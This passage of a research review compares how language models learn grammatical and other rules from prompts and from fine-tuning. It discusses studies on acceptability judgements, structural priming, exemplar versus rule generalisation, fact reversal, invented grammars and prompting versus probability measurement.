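Some evidence does concern grammar, but it comes from plain sentences instead of input-output pairs. In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 and five sizes of Meta's OPT model up to 1,000 tokens of context, then tested each model's preference for grammatical sentences using BLiMP and a smaller collection, SyntaxGym.

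| Sentences before the test pair | Largest change in accuracy on BLiMP |
|---|---|
| Grammatical, same kind of construction | Up to 20 points higher |
| Ungrammatical, same kind of violation | More than 70 points lower |
| Ungrammatical, other kinds of violation | Up to 20 points lower |
| Unrelated Wikipedia text | No significant change |

The 70-point fall occurred in the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion weights, after more than 700 tokens of ungrammatical sentences. Its accuracy ended far below chance, so the model had started to prefer ungrammatical sentences rather than merely becoming confused. Unlike the models in the flipped-label tests, it had no labels to reverse and no instruction to follow.

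A model that loses 70 points must have started above 70%, so it had less than 30 points to gain. Such a drop therefore doesn't show that models learn bad grammar from context more easily than good grammar.

Research on structural priming finds smaller shifts between two grammatical options. After "The girl gave the ball to the boy", people are more likely to reuse that structure instead of the alternative, as in "The girl gave the boy the ball". *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) treats priming as a simple form of in-context learning. It reports that language models, like people, respond more strongly when the earlier sentence uses a less expected structure. Bayes' rule gives a similar pattern, since an output shifts the odds between rules most when the preferred rule makes it unlikely. If the priming result also applies to choosing between rules, a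 single example that distinguishes them should shift a model further than an ambiguous one.

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, looked for this effect inside Llama models. They had a model read several sentences with the same structure and averaged its activity at the verb. They then added this average to the model's activity on a new sentence with no context. In the middle and later layers, this moved the model towards the earlier structure for all 22 verbs they tested. But it did not reproduce the stronger response to less expected sentences, so the averaged activity captures only part of what the context does.

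### Switching in each direction

A prompt that teaches the hierarchical rule has an advantage because its outputs are ordinary English. Most pre-trained models already favour AGREE-SUBJECT, and exemplars such as "My zebra by the yaks swims" follow the same pattern as nearly all their training text. The 20-point gain from grammatical context suggests that such sentences can remove some of the remaining errors. Warstadt and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments also suggest that a few disambiguating examples are enough after extensive pre-training, but fine-tuning changed the model's weights, which examples in a prompt do not.

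The linear rule is harder to teach in principle. An exemplar of MOVE-FIRST must contain a question such as "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" Even a model that has inferred the rule must still produce "who sing does", a sequence that almost never appears in its training data. AGREE-RECENT requires only one wrong verb, so it may be easier to teach.

The fall in accuracy that Sinha and colleagues found is the best evidence that context can make a model depart from ordinary grammar, but it doesn't show that a model can learn AGREE-RECENT. BLiMP covers 12 areas of grammar, and its ungrammatical sentences don't all follow a rule based on word position. Even a prompt full of sentences like "My zebra by the yaks swim" would fit a rival rule: find the subject, then use the wrong verb form. A model following that rule would give the same answers as AGREE-RECENT while relying on syntax.

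For "My zebra by the yak", AGREE-RECENT gives "swims" and the wrong-form rule gives "swim". AGREE-SUBJECT also gives "swims", so the sentence is ambiguous between AGREE-RECENT and AGREE-SUBJECT. A prompt meant to teach AGREE-RECENT would therefore need ambiguous examples like this one to rule out the wrong-form rule, and disambiguating examples to rule out AGREE-SUBJECT.

Models can learn some rules that no human language has. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that ten labelled sentences were enough for above-chance accuracy on several grammars based on word position, though judging a sentence is easier than producing one. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, had models produce text in invented languages that combined rare features with ones no known language has. The prompts described the rules but included no example outputs. At least one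 model clearly followed each rule, and some translations matched the answer key exactly, but results varied widely. The models included GPT-4o and a Llama model without instruction training, which showed weaker effects. The study is further evidence that a description can get a model to follow an unnatural rule, but it didn't test how many examples would have the same effect.

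## Does learning from a prompt favour different rules than fine-tuning does?

A language model can generalise differently from the same examples depending on whether they are in its prompt or its fine-tuning data. Neither method is consistently better, because the outcome varies with the task, the number of examples and how researchers measure success. No comparison of the two appears to have tested whether models favour a hierarchical or a linear rule for English, so the evidence about syntax is indirect. In the earlier work on question formation, mT5 after fine-tuning and GPT-4 after prompting both usually moved the main auxiliary, but this isn't a controlled comparison because the models differ and mT5 had 100,000 examples while GPT-4 had eight.

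### Why the route could matter

Suppose a model with weights θ receives a set of examples D and then has to produce an output y for a new input x. The two routes use D differently:

Fine-tuning: D changes θ to θ*, and the model answers with P(y | x; θ*)

In-context learning: θ stays the same, and the model answers with P(y | D, x; θ)

After fine-tuning, only the examples' effect on the weights remains, which is the sum of many small corrections that each reduced the error on the training outputs. In a prompt, the model can still attend to the examples when it reads a new input, so it can use details that none of the earlier answers depended on. How well it does this depends on what it learned in pre-training about using earlier text.

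The theoretical paper *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) treats a prompt as if it temporarily changed the weights. The model computes this change anew for each input, whereas fine-tuning makes one fixed change for all inputs. Full fine-tuning must also store new information in the same weights that hold everything from pre-training. A prompt leaves those weights unchanged, but the model loses whatever doesn't fit in its context window.

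Fine-tuning can also change which rules a model favours when it learns from a prompt. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) had Qwen models predict the values of unknown mathematical functions from up to 49 examples. The predictions looked more like those of a learner that expects jagged functions than one that expects smooth functions, though part of this came from the scoring method. Fine-tuning on smooth functions shifted the predictions towards smoothness.

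### Rules and exemplars

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, compared two ways of generalising. A rule-based learner uses only the features it needs to explain the examples. An exemplar-based learner compares a new item with earlier ones on every feature and gives it the label of whichever is most similar. Here is an illustration with made-up labels:

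| Item | Label |
|---|---|
| Red circle | zup |
| Red square | zup |
| Blue square | fep |
| Blue circle | ? |

Colour alone explains all three labels, so a rule-based learner calls the blue circle a "fep". For an exemplar-based learner, the blue circle is as similar to the red circle as to the blue square, so "zup" and "fep" are equally likely.

Chan and colleagues first trained small transformers on items made of two lists of numbers, so that neither feature was favoured at the start. To test learning in the weights, they kept each item's label fixed throughout training. These networks always followed the rule. To test learning from context, they trained other networks on sequences whose labels changed at random, which forced the networks to use the labels in the context. These networks split their answers evenly between two labels, as an exemplar-based learner would. This wasn't random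 guessing, which would sometimes have produced the third label in the context.

Learning from context doesn't always favour exemplars. When Chan and colleagues trained a network on sequences that required a rule, it generalised by rule in context too.

Chan and colleagues then gave a pre-trained language model with 70 billion weights a similar test, using words for shapes and colours. The model already favoured colour, so they compared its answers with those in a control test where neither feature predicted the label better. Its answers shifted towards whichever feature was predictive, so its generalisation was partly rule-based. This shift was smaller in a model with seven billion weights and almost absent in one with a billion. They suggest that language contains many patterns in which a few features decide the answer, and that only large models learn to use this in a prompt. They did not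 fine-tune these models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models favour different rules when learning from a prompt than when fine-tuned.

One could build the same test from agreement, with the number of the subject and the number of the nearest noun as the two features:

| Phrase | Verb |
|---|---|
| My zebra by the yak | swims |
| My zebra by the yaks | swims |
| My zebras by the yaks | swim |
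| My zebras by the yak | ? |

"My zebra by the yaks swims" rules out AGREE-RECENT, the rule that a verb agrees with the most recent noun, because "swims" agrees with "zebra" and not "yaks". A rule-based learner would therefore choose "swim" for the last phrase, but an exemplar-based learner could choose either form. If some models learn from prompts in an exemplar-based way, examples with a singular subject and a plural attractor might not help them with a plural subject and a singular attractor. However, a pre-trained model has already learned a lot about English agreement, so it might not behave like Chan's small networks.

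### Conclusions from new facts

Learning from a prompt and fine-tuning differ most when a model has to draw conclusions from facts it has just learned. Researchers either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts or put the set in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it gave to different answers.

One test measured whether models could reverse facts. Summify's *Stanford CS25*, an online summary of a lecture on this research, gives the example "Daphne Bingington is the director of A Journey Through Time", followed by a question about who directed the film. Accuracy was 26% after fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing, and 99% when the facts were in the prompt. In one version of the test, the fine-tuned model scored close to zero because it always chose names it had learned to produce during training.

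Another test used syllogisms. From "all X include Y" and "all Y include Z", the model should conclude that all X include Z. Prompting worked much better than fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model scored somewhat above chance, perhaps because it had learned to associate the words.

The prompt's advantage was smaller or reversed in other tests. The model was worse at reversing facts in its prompt when nonsense words replaced plausible names. On a larger set of facts about categories and their properties, prompting was only moderately better than fine-tuning overall, and it hardly helped with held-out categories. A smaller version of the model did worse on syllogisms from a prompt than after fine-tuning.

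The researchers also improved fine-tuning by adding inferences to the training data. They had a model read the facts in a prompt and write down what followed from them. From "trillips are taller than zax", for example, it could infer that zax are shorter than trillips. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data worked about as well as prompting for the film-director type of reversal, and often better for the facts about categories. The weights can evidently store the reversed facts, but the model doesn't learn them from fine-tuning on the original sentences alone.

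*Latent learning* (2025) attributes such failures to the way training changes weights. A model tends not to learn information that its current task doesn't require, even if a later task will. Retrieving the original examples and putting them in the context made this information usable. The same could happen with syntax, since a model can answer ambiguous questions correctly without working out which auxiliary belongs to the main clause.

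Learning a fact is quite different from learning to form questions, but one preliminary experiment taught a procedure. Gemini had to transform mathematical expressions by invented rules, such as replacing "sin" with "meep", and apply the rules in new combinations. Prompting generally did better than fine-tuning with few examples. Fine-tuning improved with more examples, while prompting changed little.

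### Strings from invented grammars

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught artificial languages to 18 open models with 0.5 billion to 13 billion weights, both by fine-tuning and by prompting. The languages came from context-free grammars, which build strings out of nested phrases, and most used digits or letters as words. Each model received between 1 and 1,024 strings, with no instructions. Ghosh and colleagues used the best number of passes through the data for fine-tuning and the best number of repetitions for the prompt.

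They argue that one can't compare prompting with fine-tuning by the probabilities that the models give to grammatical strings. A fine-tuned model has new weights and processes the test string alone, while a prompted model has its old weights and processes the test string after many others. Either difference can raise or lower the probability of every string. As a model is given more examples, it also gives higher probabilities to ungrammatical strings that resemble them.

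They therefore tested whether each model could separate grammatical strings from near misses. To make a near miss, they added, deleted or replaced one symbol and checked that the grammar didn't allow the result. In one grammar, for instance, every 9 begins the sequence "9 8 7", so changing it to "9 8 8" breaks the rules. The score can be written as:

AUC = P(loss on a grammatical string < loss on a near miss)

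The loss is low when the model gives a string a high probability for its length. An AUC of 1 means every grammatical string has a lower loss than every near miss, and 0.5 is chance level. Adding the same amount to every loss doesn't change the AUC.

With enough training strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Prompted models varied much more, with model-family averages ranging from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral when given up to 32 strings. Fine-tuning beat prompting in most models when the test strings came from the same language as the examples, though three models with about seven billion parameters did nearly as well when prompted. Prompted models did worst when the language used tokens that were rare in pre-training, and the choice of tokens affected fine-tuned models less.

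Ghosh and colleagues then changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on strings from the altered languages. Fine-tuning and learning from a prompt did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language with one changed rule. The training strings in this test give no evidence for the changed rules, whereas ambiguous questions fit the hierarchical rule. A model that had learned the original grammar perfectly would therefore have reason to reject some of the new strings, so the similar results are weak evidence about which rule each method favours when two rules fit the training data.

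To compare preferences more directly, they measured whether the same strings had high or low loss after fine-tuning and after prompting. The correlation between the losses was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. The two methods therefore seem to give more similar results when a model has only partly learned the language. A lower correlation doesn't show what either model has learned instead, and it was calculated only from the losses, not from the test with near misses.

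### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Reversing a fact requires information that is in the examples but isn't needed for the training task, and a prompted model can still retrieve it from the prompt. Recognising new strings from the same grammar requires the regularities that fine-tuning reinforces with every string. Prompting can therefore do better on the first task and fine-tuning on the second without contradiction.

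The amount of data also matters, but prompting doesn't always do better than fine-tuning when there are few examples. *Few shot Fine tuning vs. In context Learning* (2023) gave models from Meta's OPT family 16 examples of ordinary inference and tested them on HANS, which checks whether models rely on shortcuts such as word overlap. Fine-tuning did better at most model sizes, and a prompted model with 30 billion weights did only about as well as a fine-tuned one with 6.7 billion. Some HANS items depend on identifying the subject, so HANS is closer to the syntactic question than tests using facts or digit strings, though it is still an indirect test.

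Ghosh and colleagues ran a similar comparison on MNLI, the general collection of inference examples, and found that fine-tuning did better than prompting even on kinds of text missing from the training examples. This conflicts with their formal-language results, where the two methods tied. They suspect that some models had already seen MNLI, and they doubt that changing the type of text makes the task truly different. They also object that some studies favouring prompts fine-tuned their models too briefly.

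A model can reach similar accuracy by learning from a prompt and by fine-tuning, yet favour different rules. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 the same examples in the same order, either in a prompt or through fine-tuning. Each example was a pair of numbers from 0 to 99, labelled "Baz" or "Rud" according to which side of a straight line it fell on. They then tested the model on all 10,000 possible pairs.

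Accuracy was similar, but the prompted model more often labelled a pair by which of its numbers was larger, even where this was wrong. It was also sensitive to label order. When "Baz" and "Rud" alternated strictly in the prompt, it predicted the next label in the pattern for every test pair, including pairs whose correct labels were in the prompt. The fine-tuned model's representations had collapsed into two groups, one for each label, while the prompted model's representations kept more detail about the numbers.

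Confavreux and colleagues conclude that prompting preserves preferences from pre-training more strongly than fine-tuning does. If this holds for syntax, a model that already favours AGREE-SUBJECT should be more likely to keep that rule when given ambiguous examples in a prompt than when fine-tuned on them. However, their task was classifying pairs of numbers, which is very different from grammatical agreement, and the result depends on which preference pre-training has produced.

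### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

The form of a prompt can make a model look worse at grammar than it is. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) illustrates this with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". One can give a model the phrase alone and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word, or put the phrase inside a question about which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

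Hu and Levy tested three versions of Flan-T5, a T5 model trained to follow instructions, and three OpenAI models. For grammar they used 735 sentence pairs, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They compared the probabilities each model gave the two sentences, asked the model whether each sentence was good English, and asked it which of the two was better. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best results. For models that did better than chance, asking them to choose between two sentences worked better than asking about one at a time.

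In Hu and Levy's experiments, which also covered word prediction and plausibility, models' answers to prompts matched direct measurements of their probabilities less closely as the task and prompt moved further from predicting the next word. A model can therefore favour "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and still answer wrongly when asked about the sentence. Hu and Levy compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for language models, arguing that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence and that extra time wouldn't help it recover from a mistake. On either view, a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't show that the model's probabilities are wrong.

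Hu and Levy used no examples in their prompts, and they accept that examples might narrow the gap. Mueller and colleagues' transformation prompts included examples, but GPT-3 had trouble with the task itself, so its poor scores on question formation are weak evidence about which questions it would assign higher probability. Fine-tuning gives a model much more practice at the task, so someone comparing only written answers could mistake the effect of that practice for a stronger preference for syntax.
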